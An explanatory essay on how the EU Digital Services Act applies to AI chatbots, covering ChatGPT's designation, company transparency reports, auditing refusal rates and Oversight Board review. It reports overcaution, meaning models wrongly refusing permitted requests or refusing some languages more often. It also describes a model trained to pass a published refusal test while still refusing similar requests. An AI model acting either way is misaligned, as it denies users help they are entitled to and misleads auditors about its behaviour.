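OpenAI's reports follow roughly the same division. Its 2024 report lists account bans, restrictions on shared conversations and the removal of forum posts as moderation, but not refusals. The company also reviews decisions about custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up and can share. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* explains that during an appeal, the creator may still be able to use the restricted GPT privately but can't edit it. This is an ordinary platform appeal, because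 a reviewer can examine a fixed item that a user made.

On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announces that ChatGPT has been designated a "very large online search engine", a category for search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 185.6 million monthly users there in the six months to September.

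The designation gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with additional duties. The company must assess and reduce risks, including those to fundamental rights, elections, public security and users' well-being. It must also pay for independent audits and give qualified researchers access to data. None of these duties gives users a right to appeal a refused request.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but often answers without doing so. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. This is plausible, since the same model selects sources, summarizes them and omits some material. But before the designation, the law professor Joan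 Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the DSA's basic categories of service.

| Decision | Do the DSA's rules on reasons and complaints apply? | Do the extra duties for very large services apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes a public post | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI stops a user from sharing a custom GPT publicly | Probably | Uncertain, since the designation is for search |
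| OpenAI bans an account over content | At least in some cases | Uncertain |
| ChatGPT declines a private request without searching | Probably not | Possibly, if the chat function is a related system |
| ChatGPT leaves a website out of its search results | Uncertain for the website's owner | Yes, from January 2027 |

Anthropic's DSA report covers only the features of Claude.ai that the company considers within the law's scope. It includes bans and web addresses that an outside search provider blocks on Anthropic's instructions, but mentions training only as background. Readers can therefore learn how Anthropic handles a banned account, but not how often Claude wrongly refuses a permitted request.

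This gap is partly justified, because requiring a statement of reasons for every refusal would produce a vast number of notices, many about trivial requests. The DSA's approach to systemic risk suits the problem better because it lets a regulator ask whether a model refuses too much political speech or treats some languages worse than others.

### Reviewing many refusals together

A user can rarely tell from one refusal whether a model has a wider fault. If a model wrongly refused 1% of permitted requests in English and 2% in Arabic, few users would notice, although Arabic speakers would face twice as many mistakes. An auditor could find the difference by sending a large number of equivalent requests in both languages. For two refusal rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of requests needed in each language is roughly:

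*7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

With this constant, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here the auditor needs about 2,300 requests in each language, which a program can easily send.

Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the DSA will let vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, while others can use data that is publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface. Private conversations aren't publicly accessible, so most researchers studying refusals will still need to write their own test requests. Those tests can find differences between topics or languages, but they may miss the unusual requests that cause trouble for nurses or novelists.

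Companies could help by publishing refusal rates, but a single overall rate would be hard to interpret. It might rise because the model became too cautious or because more people asked for help with crimes. A better measure would be the refusal rate on a fixed set of requests that the company's rules permit, reported separately for each topic, language and model version. The company should count partial answers separately from refusals.

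The company would also have an incentive to train its model on the published test. The model could then do well on those questions but still refuse similar ones. An independent auditor could reduce this problem by keeping some of the test secret and regularly replacing questions.

Individual complaints can supply new test cases. A user whose request was refused could submit it for review and agree to let the company use it without identifying details. If a reviewer decided that the rules permit an answer, the company would write perhaps 200 variations of the request, test the current model on them, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model. The user would eventually receive a decision, and the correction would help other people with similar requests.

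This would combine some of the benefits of an appeal with the precision of a large test. It wouldn't help with an urgent request, and most complaints would have to wait or go unexamined. Reviewers should choose some cases at random as well as those that attract the most complaints, because a serious fault may affect only a small group of users and so draw few complaints.

Some test cases will show that the rule itself is unclear. A court or an outside board is better placed than a classifier team to decide, for instance, how much detail a novelist should get about a terrorist's methods. The Oversight Board has long made such decisions for Meta's platforms, and it took a similar approach to models in its study of political refusals. The Board can bind Meta over a particular post, but it has no such power over answers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those companies could also be reluctant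 to accept its authority because Meta funds it.

The Oversight Board is now preparing industry-wide guidance on chatbots for teenagers. In *Governing Chatbots for 13 - 17 Year Olds*, it asks for public comments on minimum ages, parental controls, restrictions on prompts and default settings, and on how well models handle dangerous conversations and sensitive topics in languages with little training data. The Board wants to protect teenagers' access to information and freedom of expression as well as their safety, and notes that some companies have simply limited their chatbots to adults.

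Collective review suits this subject because a restriction on teenagers affects millions of people who are unlikely to appeal. A 15-year-old who can't get an answer about sexual health may be too embarrassed to ask a company to reconsider, particularly if a parent might see the complaint. A board can examine the rule without making any teenager explain why they asked, and can consult doctors, parents and teenagers. The board's white paper will be advisory, so its effect will depend on whether companies adopt it or regulators make parts of it mandatory.

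Age checks will still produce individual mistakes, which a study of average error rates can't correct. OpenAI gives customers in Italy 60 days to verify their age before it disables their accounts. An adult whose documents the system wrongly rejects needs a person to look at them and restore the account.
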